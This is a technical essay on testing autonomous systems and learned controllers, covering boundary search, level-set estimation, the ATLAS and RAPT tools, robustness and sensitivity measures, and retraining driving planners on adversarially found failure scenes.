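An operator can't tell from a list of the worst failures where a system is safe to use. Suppose the ten worst results for a driving system all come from icy roads at more than 100 km/h. These results don't help someone setting a speed limit for wet roads, who needs to know the speed above which the car no longer brakes well enough on a wet road. Running the same search for longer probably won't help, because the adversary will keep choosing icy roads. The tester has to search for the conditions where the score crosses the threshold for acceptable performance, rather than those where it is lowest.

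A different aim makes different tests worth running. If a system has probability p of failing a test, the result gives on average

$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$

bits of information. A test with a 99% chance of failure gives 0.08 bits, while a test with a 50% chance gives 1 bit, about twelve times as much. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, argues along the same lines that testers learn little where a vehicle will almost surely succeed or almost surely fail.

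Section 5.4.5 of the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers outlier detection, which flags results far from the average, and boundary search, which looks for places where the output changes rapidly. Outlier detection alone can miss a large failing region. If a system scores 0.9 in three quarters of the condition space and 0.6 in the rest, the average is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.13. The low scores are only 1.7 standard deviations below the average, so a rule that flags results more than 3 standard deviations away would miss them all.

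According to the guidebook, these methods let testers characterise the safe and effective regions efficiently and decide where to spend their real-world tests. Connecting a simulation to the statistical tools requires extra resources. The guidebook doesn't specify how many runs to make or how precisely to locate the boundary, so testers have to decide both.

### Bisection along one condition

When only one condition varies, the boundary may be a single threshold, which bisection finds quickly. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road somewhere between 0 and 64 metres ahead of a car. The tester knows that the car can't stop in 0 metres and can stop in 64, and always tests the midpoint of the remaining interval.

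| Run | Distance | Result | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 m | pass | 0 and 32 m |
| 2 | 16 m | fail | 16 and 32 m |
| 3 | 24 m | pass | 16 and 24 m |
| 4 | 20 m | fail | 20 and 24 m |
| 5 | 22 m | fail | 22 and 24 m |
| 6 | 23 m | pass | 22 and 23 m |

Six runs locate the threshold to within 1/64 of the range, and four more would bring that down to about 6 centimetres. Testing every whole metre would take 63 runs.

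This method gives wrong results when there are isolated pockets of failure. Suppose the car's detector also misses pedestrians between 40 and 43 metres away. Bisection never runs a test above 32 metres, so the tester concludes that every distance beyond 23 metres is safe. If the pocket lies between 31 and 32.5 metres instead, run 1 fails, the search moves to longer distances, and after six runs it puts the threshold between 32 and 33 metres. The car's behaviour does change there, but the tester would wrongly conclude that it fails at every shorter distance.

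A tester therefore needs a reason to expect only one crossing before relying on bisection. Braking has one, because a longer distance always makes stopping easier, but nothing similar applies to a neural network's ability to detect people. Without such a reason, the tester can start with 20 evenly spaced runs, about 3 metres apart, which will hit any pocket wider than that. Wherever two neighbouring runs give different results, bisecting the gap with two more runs narrows that crossing to less than a metre.

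### Adaptation heat maps

Bisection is most attractive when each test takes a lot of computation. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) studies controllers that can keep learning after release. Each test changes the controller's environment, trains the controller further there, and checks whether it adapts. The paper's tool, AlphaTest, looks for the boundary between changes the controller can adapt to and changes it can't.

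The worked example is the Cart-Pole task, with a cart of mass 1 and a pole of mass 0.1. The tester wants to know whether the controller can adapt to heavier carts and poles, with masses up to 10 and 4 respectively. The controller counts as having adapted if, after further training, it keeps the pole up for an average of at least 380 steps out of 500. AlphaTest tries increasingly large changes until the controller fails to adapt. It then bisects between a failure and a success, changing one mass at a time.

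| Cart mass | Pole mass | Successful training runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 of 3 | doesn't adapt |
| 5.5 | 4 | 1 of 3 | doesn't adapt |
| 5.5 | 2.05 | 2 of 3 | adapts |

The last two rows form a frontier pair. Their masses differ by 32% on average, within the example's 50% tolerance, although Biagiola and Tonella suggest 5% for a small change. But the two verdicts differ by only one training run. If the controller had a 50% chance of adapting in both cases, this pair of verdicts would come up a quarter of the time.

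To save training, AlphaTest assumes that heavier is always harder. If the controller adapts to a cart of 4 and a pole of 1.6, the tool counts a cart of 2 and a pole of 0.4 as a success without training there. Bisection relies on the same assumption, and it means AlphaTest would miss any failures among the lighter carts.

AlphaTest then draws a heat map with one mass along each axis. Green cells mark combinations the controller adapts to, red cells mark those it doesn't, and shades in between mark uncertain results. It fills untested cells by repeatedly averaging their neighbours until the map is complete. The example map is 20 by 20, so most of its 400 cells are probably interpolated. Further training can make the controller worse at the original task, so a second map shows whether it can still do that task after adapting.

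The adaptation volume is the share of cells to which the controller adapts. It depends on the ranges the tester chose. If a controller adapts to 60% of a map with cart masses up to 10, and to nothing heavier, extending the map to 19 halves its adaptation volume to 30%. Two controllers' adaptation volumes are therefore comparable only on the same map.

### Level-set estimation

When pockets are possible, the search has to divide its runs between refining the crossings it has found and looking for others. Level-set estimation does this with a surrogate model whose predictions include uncertainty estimates. A level set is the set of conditions where the score equals a given value, here the limit of acceptable performance.

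The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried condition a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores, and expresses the similarity as a correlation ρ that falls with distance. After a single run with score y, and no noise, the prediction elsewhere is

$\mu = m + \rho\,(y - m), \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$

where m and s are the average and spread that the tester expected beforehand. Suppose m is 0.8, s is 0.2 and the run scores 0.5. A nearby condition with a correlation of 0.9 then has a predicted score of 0.53 and an uncertainty of 0.09. For a distant one with a correlation of 0.3, they are 0.71 and 0.19. With more runs, the same calculation uses a table of all their correlations.

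The search then gives each candidate a number:

$a = 1.96\,\sigma - |\mu - L|$

where L is the limit. The range from 1.96σ below the prediction to 1.96σ above it should contain the true score 95% of the time, so a is positive when the limit falls inside that range and the model can't yet tell a pass from a failure. The table uses a limit of 0.8, with higher scores being better.

| Condition | Predicted score | Uncertainty | 95% range | a |
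|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 1.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.31 to 0.89 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.50 |

A search for the worst case would run D, which is almost certain to fail and would leave the estimated boundary unchanged. The boundary search runs C. B's pass/fail result is harder to predict than C's, but the model can already estimate B's score to within about 0.06, so running B would provide less information.

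Once no candidate has a positive value, the model has classified every candidate as above or below the limit. This classification relies on the assumption that similar conditions get similar scores. If the scores so far have changed gradually, the model will predict the untested conditions between them with little uncertainty, and it can miss a narrow region on the other side of the limit, as bisection can. A brittle system is likely to have such regions, so it makes sense to reserve some runs for randomly chosen conditions.

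### ATLAS

ATLAS applies level-set estimation to problems with up to 100 conditions. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) takes the method's boundary rule from a 2005 paper by Brent Bryan and colleagues, but usually doubles the weight on uncertainty. With the doubled weight, condition A would score 0.05 instead of −0.05, so the search would treat it as undecided.

ATLAS is limited to 650 runs. It uses 112 of them on random conditions to measure the surrogate's errors, and trains another model to predict and subtract those errors. In each later round, it runs tests in two small regions on the predicted boundary and two inside the predicted failing region, then updates the surrogate.

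The experiments that measure how much of the failing region ATLAS recovers use toy problems. The "systems" are three formulas that researchers use to test optimisation methods, with a threshold set so that 5% of the condition space counts as failing. The table gives recall, the share of the failing region that the finished surrogate labels as failing, with the recall of the better of two rival methods in brackets.

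| Number of conditions | Ackley | Rastrigin | Rosenbrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% (59%) | 51% (32%) | 79% (58%) |
| 50 | 62% (27%) | 39% (27%) | 19% (11%) |
| 100 | 21% (10%) | 19% (15%) | 41% (4%) |

ATLAS has the best recall in all nine cases, but with 100 conditions it misses between 59% and 81% of the failing region, and between 22% and 64% of the conditions it labels as failing actually pass. Gibson and colleagues adjusted some of ATLAS's settings for each formula and left the rival methods at their published settings, which favours ATLAS. With the same settings for every formula, ATLAS still had the best recall in eight of the nine cases.

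Correcting the surrogate's errors raises recall substantially. With 100 conditions and no correction, recall was 9% on Ackley, 0.2% on Rastrigin and 5% on Rosenbrock. Setting aside 50 of the 650 runs for the correction raised recall to 23%, 20% and 44%, respectively.

Gibson and colleagues also compared versions of ATLAS that search only the boundary or only the inside of the failing region. On Rosenbrock with 100 conditions, the inside-only version produced failures in 91% of its runs, yet its surrogate identified less than 1% of the failing region. The boundary-only version produced failures in 22% of its runs, and its surrogate identified 62% of the region. A search can therefore find many failures and still map very little of the region where they occur. But on Ackley the inside-only version identified more of the region, 22% against 14%, so searching both the boundary and the inside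 is a reasonable default.

They then tested image classifiers, where recall can't be calculated because nobody knows the true extent of the failing region. The failures were still informative as a group. Every image that made one classifier mistake a stingray for a great white shark showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier was relying on the background.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

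The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) looks for boundaries without needing a numerical limit. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it for test ranges that can run a simulated vehicle hundreds of thousands of times but can put the real one in the water only a few times. The guidebook lists it with JMP BEAST Mode and MARGInS as a tool for boundary testing. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version.

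RAPT sorts results into performance modes, which are distinct kinds of outcome. For example, an underwater vehicle can complete its mission safely, complete it unsafely, stay safe without completing it, or do neither. Each pair of these four modes may share a boundary, and RAPT searches for all six possible boundaries.

The early version fits a Gaussian process and gives each candidate test a value:

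$\text{information} = \text{slope}^{\,g} \times \text{uncertainty}^{\,v}$

The slope is how steeply the predicted score changes at that point. The tester sets g and v to balance refining known boundaries against exploring. A Gaussian process becomes slow with many runs, because doubling the runs multiplies the computing time by about eight. The later version therefore uses only a candidate's nearest neighbours among the tests already run. It multiplies the disagreement among their results by their average distance from the candidate. For categorical results, the disagreement is the share of pairs of neighbours with different outcomes.

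| Candidate | Outcomes of five neighbours | Disagreement | Average distance | Information, g = v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 pass, 2 fail | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 pass, 1 fail | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5 pass | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

RAPT runs candidate 2 next. Candidate 3 is the furthest from any earlier test but gets zero because its neighbours' results agree. The search can therefore leave a large region unexplored even when it contains a small area of failure, so a tester should begin with many widely spread runs. For the vehicle's field tests, Mullins set aside 30,000 of 150,000 simulated runs for this initial stage.

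After the search, RAPT groups the results. If the scores are continuous, it first finds their modes with the clustering algorithm mean shift. It then uses DBSCAN, another clustering algorithm, to split each mode into connected regions of the condition space. Neither algorithm needs the number of groups in advance. For each test, RAPT finds the closest test with a different outcome and, if the two are close enough, records them as a boundary pair. It ranks tests by the distance within their pair, so an engineer can start with the smallest change that altered the outcome.

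Mullins and colleagues tested the grouping on artificial functions with known boundaries, using 5,000 evenly spread samples. On a function with five distinct outcomes, the mean-shift version found 88% of the samples near a boundary, and every sample it picked was correct. On a continuous function, it found 86%, but only half of its picks were correct. An alternative that keeps only the steepest 10% of samples found 58%, and 76% of its picks were correct. The method is more dependable when the tester can define the outcomes in advance.

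### RAPT on an underwater vehicle

The simulated vehicle had to visit three areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a time window, and return home without hitting obstacles or entering a no-go area. RAPT varied 18 conditions, including the obstacles' positions and the start time, which determined the tidal current. The vehicle's decision-making was deliberately poor so that all four outcomes would occur.

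Mullins submitted a million runs chosen by RAPT, of which 883,000 were valid, and a million evenly spread runs, of which 850,000 were valid. RAPT took 20% fewer samples than even spacing on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on each of the others. Its samples lay about 10% closer to a boundary on average, a modest gain for so many runs. Because the true boundaries are unknown, we can't tell how much of them either method found.

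The individual pairs were more useful. In one pair, the vehicle failed to get round a barrier and gave up to reach the transmission area in time, so the run was safe but the mission was incomplete. With a slightly shorter time window, it gave up earlier, saved fuel and completed the mission. On the way home, however, it became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, ran low on fuel and committed a safety violation by crossing the no-go area. An engineer would be unlikely to guess that shortening the time window would have these effects.

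In November 2017 the team took five boundary pairs to the Navy's test range at Keyport, where they had time for 24 runs with a real vehicle. Beforehand they simulated 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen test. Most of the tests turned out to be much closer to a boundary than the original search had indicated, and some were next to boundaries it had missed.

| Behaviour tested | Result in the water |
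|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | Matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Returning early to transmit | Both tests fell on the same side until the team changed the conditions |
| Resuming the mission after transmitting | Both tests fell on the same side until the team changed the conditions |
| Transmitting before the mission areas | Matched, with one run of each test because of bad weather |

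The real currents bore almost no relation to the simulated ones, and the vehicle's speed differed too. Mullins likens the effect to shifting all the boundaries in the same direction. The team eventually saw each change of behaviour, so the boundaries were real, but the simulation predicted their exact locations poorly. The closest pairs of tests are best for finding out why the behaviour changes, but a pair to be run in the field needs to be further apart than the error in the simulation, or both tests may give the same result.

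### Boundary states

For a system that acts step by step, the boundary can also be a point in a run where the system can still avoid failure, but at least one available action can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) call this a boundary state in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*.

They find these states by backtracking, without a learned critic. A search program plays the task itself, trying one action after another. When it reaches a failure, it goes back to the last point with an untried action and continues from there. Once it completes the task, the points on its successful route where it had to turn back are the boundary states. If actions have random effects, the program has to repeat each one. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c takes

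$\ln(1-c) / \ln(1-p)$

repetitions, which is 22 for an outcome with a probability of 10% and a confidence of 90%.

Tappler and colleagues applied this to agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. They replayed the successful route up to a boundary state, handed control to the agent for 40 steps, and repeated each test ten times. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests, while one with more actions failed about 38%. Starting a little before or after the boundary states revealed failures that the original tests had missed.

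The search took minutes on a laptop, and the same tests work for any agent because they come from the game rather than from the agent's behaviour. But they cover only one successful route, so an agent that takes a different route may never reach these situations and may encounter other dangerous ones that the tests omit.

### Noisy scores

If the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails, the boundary is where the pass rate crosses a limit, and measuring that rate takes many runs. With 18 passes in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 70% to 97%. If the limit is 80%, the tester can't tell which side of the boundary this condition is on. With 63 passes in 70 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 81% to 95%, which is entirely above the limit.

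The number of runs needed to classify a condition grows with the inverse square of the distance between its true rate and the limit, so showing that a true rate of 82% is above 80% takes about 1,400 runs. Doing this many runs all along the boundary is rarely worthwhile. A map with three regions (acceptable, unacceptable and undecided) takes fewer runs than a thin line and better reflects what the runs have established.

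Noise is especially harmful to bisection because bisection never returns to a half it has ruled out. If each result has a 10% chance of being misleading, all six results are right only 53% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority raises this to 95% but takes 30 runs in total. In practice, the last few tests are so close to the threshold that their results are little better than chance, and the search should stop before then. A Gaussian process handles noise better because it can treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with others nearby.

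Mullins tested RAPT with two kinds of noise on an artificial function. When results were uncertain only near the boundaries, RAPT still found the right areas, and it lost its advantage over evenly spread sampling only once the uncertain zones overlapped. Random errors anywhere in the condition space harmed the search more. Its performance fell steeply as the error rate rose to 10%, although it remained better than evenly spread sampling. In RAPT's formula, one wrong result among five neighbours gives a disagreement of 0.4, so the search wrongly treats it as a boundary and does runs there.

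A pass/fail score can also hide an important boundary, where the system's decision changes. Mullins ran 40,000 scenarios for the underwater vehicle ten times each, with random currents and navigation errors. In one scenario, the vehicle sometimes calculated that it had enough fuel to continue and sometimes turned for home. Its pass/fail result varied less in that scenario than in others where small steering errors decided the outcome, but its closest distance to the target varied sharply because its decision changed between runs. If the harness has logged such distances, the tester can look for boundaries in the system's decisions as well as in its pass/fail results.

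### Boundaries in many dimensions

With two conditions the boundary is a line, and placing a test at every tenth of the range along it takes about 10 tests. With three conditions it is a surface and takes about 100 tests, and with 18 it has 17 dimensions and takes about 10¹⁷. Adaptive search needs fewer tests, but the number still grows. On Mullins's artificial functions, RAPT needed 500 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries with two conditions and 12,100 with three, while spreading the runs evenly took 1,100 and 26,200. The exact counts are doubtful, because the dissertation also reports 59% coverage after 1,000 runs with two conditions, which contradicts the figure of 500.

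Tests that count as close can also differ widely in a single condition. With 50 conditions, a box that contains 10% of the condition space has sides about 95% as long as the full range, so ATLAS's local regions of that size barely restrict any single condition. By Mullins's conversion, two of the underwater tests at a distance of 0.01 can differ by 27 minutes in start time, or by 457 metres in the position of a small obstacle in an area 3 kilometres wide.

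The simplest way to draw the boundary is as a slice, a map of two conditions with all the others fixed. Eighteen conditions give 153 possible pairs, and the slice for each pair depends on the fixed values. For example, the vehicle may perform acceptably in currents up to 2 metres per second in a slice with a full battery, but only up to 1 metre per second in a slice with a nearly empty one. Testers should always state the fixed values, and if they publish only one slice, it should be the unfavourable one.

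Another option is to colour each cell by the share of runs that pass when the other conditions vary according to the operating distribution. This takes more runs, and a cell with a 97% pass rate may still contain a combination that always fails. Colouring by the worst result found avoids that problem but can mark every cell as failing.

A tester can also show boundary pairs instead of drawing the surface. RAPT's interface plots each pair as two lines across a row of vertical axes, with one axis for each condition. The engineer looks for the cause among the conditions where the lines separate, because those are the ones on which the two tests differ. When there are more than two conditions, Biagiola and Tonella project the frontier pairs onto a two-dimensional plot that keeps similar pairs together, group them, and train a decision tree to find which conditions separate the groups. The plot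 loses the shape of the frontier, but the tree gives readable rules, such as a threshold on the mass of the cart.

Removing conditions that hardly affect the result may be the most effective step. Before the Keyport tests, Mullins dropped three small obstacles, whose positions had taken up six of the 18 conditions, and added the starting battery charge, leaving 13. The starting charge proved to be one of the two main influences on whether the vehicle completed its mission. With more than 16% charge, the vehicle nearly always succeeded unless the transmission window closed before it arrived.

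## Measuring robustness and sensitivity from the results

Testers can measure both robustness and sensitivity from a log of test runs. Robustness is how much disturbance the system withstands before its performance becomes unacceptable, and sensitivity is how strongly each condition affects the score. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from pedestrians, and its closest gap shrinks from 6 metres on a dry road to 2 metres on a soaked one. The car is sensitive to water on the road because the gap shrinks so much, but it is also robust to it because the gap stays above the limit.

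### Robustness measures

Now suppose the car's sensors can get the pedestrian's position wrong. The tester sets a maximum error, searches within that limit for the error that brings the car closest to the pedestrian, and also tries random errors within the same limit.

| Largest error allowed | Smallest gap the search found | Random errors the car coped with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.0 m | 100% |
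| 0.5 m | 1.6 m | 100% |
| 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 100% |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 99% |
| 2.0 m | 0 m (collision) | 93% |

Each figure in the middle column is a worst score within a stated disturbance, and the column as a whole is a curve of score against disturbance size. The smallest disturbance that causes a failure lies where the curve drops below the limit, here between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. In symbols, if s(δ) is the score under disturbance δ and L is the limit,

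$w(\varepsilon) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(\delta), \qquad r = \min\{\|\delta\| : s(\delta) < L\}$

where w(ε) is the worst score for disturbances up to size ε, and r is the size of the smallest one that causes a failure.

The whole curve is worth publishing because two systems with the same r can perform very differently beyond it, with one missing the limit slightly and the other failing badly. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) measures success at several levels of noise in a walking robot's speed commands. At the highest noise level, the robot succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 73% for a version trained against an adversary.

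When a disturbance combines several quantities, the tester needs a rule for its overall size. One option is to divide each error by its usual spread and take the largest result. If position errors usually have a spread of 0.5 metres and speed errors 0.5 metres per second, an error of 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second has size 2. A different rule can change which disturbance counts as the smallest one that causes a failure, so the test report should state the rule used.

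The smallest disturbance a search finds is only an upper limit on r, because the search may have missed a smaller one. The three-input linear classifier described earlier can flip when every input moves by 0.17, but a tester who found only the second-worst combination of directions would report 0.24, which is 40% too high. The worst score found can be too optimistic for the same reason. If 5,000 runs produce no failure below 1.3 metres, a tester can report that result but can't conclude that the car withstands every error below 1.3 metres.

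### Sensitivity measures and interactions

The simplest measure of sensitivity is a one-at-a-time effect, which is the change in the score when one condition changes and the others stay at a baseline. Suppose an image classifier has these accuracies.

| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 95% | 93% |
| Fog | 94% | 60% |

Fog alone lowers performance by 1 point and glare alone by 2, so a tester who adds the separate losses expects 92% when both are present. The actual loss is 35 points, and 32 of them come from the interaction between fog and glare. Testing one condition at a time from clear weather cannot reveal this interaction. LENS's importance score, which replaces one field at a time around a bad input, can miss interactions for the same reason. With ten conditions that are each on or off, one-at-a-time testing takes 11 settings, and adding every pair takes 45 more. Testing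 all of these settings would still miss a failure that needs three conditions together.

Variance-based indices include interactions. The first-order index of a condition is the share of the score's variance that the condition explains by itself, and the total index adds every interaction it takes part in:

$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_{-i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$

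Here $Y$ is the score, $X_i$ is the condition and $X_{-i}$ is all the other conditions. The shares depend on how often each condition occurs. The next table gives them for the classifier, assuming fog and glare occur independently.

| Source of variance | Each present half the time | Fog 5% of the time, glare 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fog by itself | 33% | 13% |
| Glare by itself | 37% | 18% |
| Interaction | 29% | 69% |

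In the second case, fog's total index is 13% + 69% = 82%. A large gap between the first-order and total indices suggests that one-at-a-time tests will mislead. The usual way to estimate the indices for k conditions takes N × (k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten conditions and N = 1,000. A tester can instead compute the indices from the critic's predictions, as long as the critic is accurate in ordinary conditions as well as bad ones.

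### Why an adversary's runs distort sensitivity

An adversary spends most of its runs where the system fails, so sensitivity computed from those runs describes the failing region. Suppose an adversary tests the classifier on 1,000 images: 900 with fog and glare, 40 with fog only, 40 with glare only and 20 clear. The classifier is about 61% accurate on images with fog and 94% on images without, so fog appears to lower accuracy by about 32 points. In ordinary use, where fog occurs 5% of the time and glare 10%, the difference is 4.2 points.

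The measured effect can also be too small. If the adversary had tested only foggy images with glare, fog would never vary in the log and its measured effect would be zero.

Reweighting the runs, as in importance sampling, can correct the first case. But a clear image then gets a weight of about 43 and a foggy one with glare a weight of 0.006, so a few images carry almost all the weight. The effective number of runs, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, is about 27 out of 1,000. The weights also can't correct for the adversary's choices within a group. If it always picked the thickest fog, its foggy images don't represent ordinary fog.

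Fresh samples are usually the better choice. Once the search has found that fog and glare interact, 250 new images drawn at random from each of the four combinations would measure that 32-point interaction to within about 8 points.

### The Sandia and Purdue flight controller

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (2022), Raz, Nolan and colleagues from George Mason University, Purdue University and Sandia National Laboratories studied the robustness and decisions of one flight controller. In their simulation, an unpowered passenger vehicle makes an emergency descent from an altitude of 30 kilometres, at 3 kilometres per second, to level flight at 3 kilometres. Each second, the controller observes the time, altitude, speed and flight-path angle (how steeply the vehicle is climbing or descending), then picks one of 11 angles of attack between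 −20° and 20°. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning over 500,000 simulated descents.

The team used sampling rather than a learned adversary. They varied several starting conditions at once with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each condition's range into as many equally probable slices as there are runs and uses each slice once.

| What they varied | What happened |
|---|---|
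| Starting altitude, speed and path angle, one at a time | With 30% variation, the vehicle failed only from high altitudes |
| All three together, 50 runs per setting | Every run succeeded only up to 5% variation in altitude, 10% in path angle and 20% in speed |
| Angle of attack, overridden for 5 seconds | The vehicle recovered from changes in the first 20 seconds and failed after changes at 25 seconds or later |
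| Angle of attack, with random errors | No failure at ±2°, and a failure at ±4° after 1,000 runs |
| Altitude reading, falsified for 10 seconds | Moderate errors in the first 20 seconds had no noticeable effect, but later ones caused failures |
| Altitude reading, falsified at random times for 5 seconds | Some descents failed |

The controller is least robust to changes in starting altitude. A 5% variation is 1.5 kilometres, and about 38% of its training descents started higher than 31.5 kilometres, so a lack of training at those altitudes can't fully explain the failures. The 10% figure for path angle is hard to interpret because the nominal angle is zero. Fifty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

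The ±2° tolerance applies to random errors, which mostly cancel out. Over 35 one-second steps, random errors of up to 2° typically add up to about 7 degree-seconds, while an adversary that always chose a 2° error in the same direction would accumulate 70 degree-seconds. The controller might compensate for a constant error, but these tests can't show whether it would.

Raz and colleagues explained the controller's decisions with SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs using Shapley values. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the classifier example, fog causes a loss of 1 point if it is added first and 33 points if it is added after glare, so its share of the loss is the average, 17. Glare's share is 18, and the two shares add up to the full 35-point loss.

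SHAP ranked altitude as the strongest influence on the chosen angle of attack, followed by speed. Raz and colleagues use this to help explain why the controller handles changes in altitude poorly. However, the values they publish for one descent raise a problem, because SHAP contributions plus a constant must add up to the model's output.

| Angle of attack chosen | Altitude's contribution | Speed's contribution | Sum for all four inputs |
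|---|---|---|---|
| −8° | 1.28 | 3.67 | 5.58 |
| −10° | 3.35 | 1.92 | 5.58 |
| 0° | 5.21 | 0.10 | 5.58 |
| 20° | 5.37 | −0.02 | 5.58 |

The sum stays the same while the chosen angle changes by 30°, so the output that SHAP was explaining apparently didn't change. One possible cause is that the team rescaled all the inputs to between 0 and 1 for this analysis, which would give wrong outputs if the controller had learned from unscaled values. The ranking needs rechecking before anyone relies on it. The robustness tests don't depend on SHAP and are the better evidence about altitude.

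Even a correct ranking doesn't show what happens when an important input is absent, as Raz (2023) points out in a later talk, *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*. Raz proposes testing this directly, for example by removing the most important input or keeping only the least important one, and describes this as work in progress. In the classifier example, fog's Shapley value is 17 points, but clearing the fog from a scene with glare restores 33 points. *STACHE* (2025) similarly objects that SHAP produces scores instead of concrete alternative situations.

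The team also compared the controller with a mathematically optimal descent, but only from the nominal start, where the optimal descent took 27.1 seconds and the controller took 35.5. Computing the optimal descent from the high altitudes where the controller failed would show whether any controller could have succeeded there.

### Operating limits, live tests and new versions

Raz and colleagues suggest using the measured tolerances to set requirements for the parts around the controller. For example, the flight-control system might have to hold the angle of attack to within 2° of the command. The requirement should be stricter than the measured tolerance, because testing gives only an upper limit on the true tolerance, and the margin should be wider if the search was short. Engineers can also build limits into the controller itself. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based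 Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a simulated flight controller that may choose only from a set of admissible actions.

Interactions between conditions affect how much of a system's operation a limit rules out. Banning the classifier in all fog would exclude 5% of its operation, while banning it only in fog with glare would exclude 0.5% and still remove the worst case. The narrower limit works only if the operator or the system can recognise both conditions. For continuous conditions, the threshold values for a limit come from a boundary map.

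Sensitivity results help a tester choose live tests by identifying the conditions that strongly affect the score, which the tester should set deliberately and measure accurately. If the tester draws 20 tests from ordinary operation, there is only a 10% chance that any will include fog and glare together. If the tester instead sets both conditions in all 20, the tester should expect about eight errors.

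To compare two versions, the tester should search each one afresh with the same budget. Replaying the old version's failures favours the new version, because the new version's own failures may be elsewhere. Differential stress testing, which searches for cases where one version fails and the other doesn't, helps find what has become worse. The overall comparison should use the whole curve, since one version may do better with small disturbances and the other with large ones.

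### Retraining on found failures

Developers can also add the failures to the training data. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, neural networks that turn camera images into a path for a car. Producing realistic video of one scene takes about 1.4 hours of GPU time, so they searched without video. They copied the part of each planner that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to feed the copy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of images. The adversary used gradients through this copy to steer another car towards a collision.

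For each attack, a separate program searched for a safe escape. If no escape cleared the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction time, the researchers discarded the scene, which removed 15% of attacks. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining scenes, mixed them with ordinary driving, and retrained the planner with the escape as the right answer. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also aims for scenarios that are dangerous but survivable.

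The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP, a separate simulated test in which the planner drives the car. Each retrained planner learned from 50 scenes.

| Source of the retraining scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

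Attacking the planner itself mattered a great deal for DiffusionDrive, while SparseDrive got most of the benefit from scenes aimed at the other planner. Part of DiffusionDrive's advantage over the scripted hazards came from better escape paths, since using the new escapes with the scripted hazards lowered its rate from 34.3% to 30.8%. Ordinary driving worsened only slightly. Collision rates on recorded everyday scenes hardly changed, and SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres.

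Other results from 2026 are less consistent. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), retraining lowered SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's collision rate before retraining was almost twice the one Seyam and colleagues measured, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable. *RiskStage* (2026) tried training mixtures with 0% to 100% adversarial scenes and found that a higher share did not necessarily improve driving.

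The way developers choose the final model can exaggerate the gain from retraining. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports the retrained checkpoint with the lowest collision rate among those with a route completion rate above 0.3. If eight checkpoints each have a true collision rate of 20%, and each gets 100 test runs, the best will typically score about 14% by luck. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on a separate set of scenarios removes this bias. A car that often stops early may also collide less without driving any better, and publishing the completion rate lets readers check for this.

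The drop in ordinary performance is easier to see in simulated robots. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, changed the strength of each joint command by up to 30%, or 50% for the four-legged Ant. They used an evolutionary search to find the most harmful changes for the original controller, retrained the controller on them, and then tested it on newly generated ones. A score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert controller.

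| Robot | Test | Original | Retrained on random changes | Retrained on searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 111 | 103 | 84 |
| Hopper | Searched changes | 14 | 57 | 84 |
| HalfCheetah | Undisturbed | 97 | 94 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah | Searched changes | 12 | 52 | 55 |
| Ant | Undisturbed | 120 | 134 | 130 |
| Ant | Searched changes | −21 | 56 | 92 |

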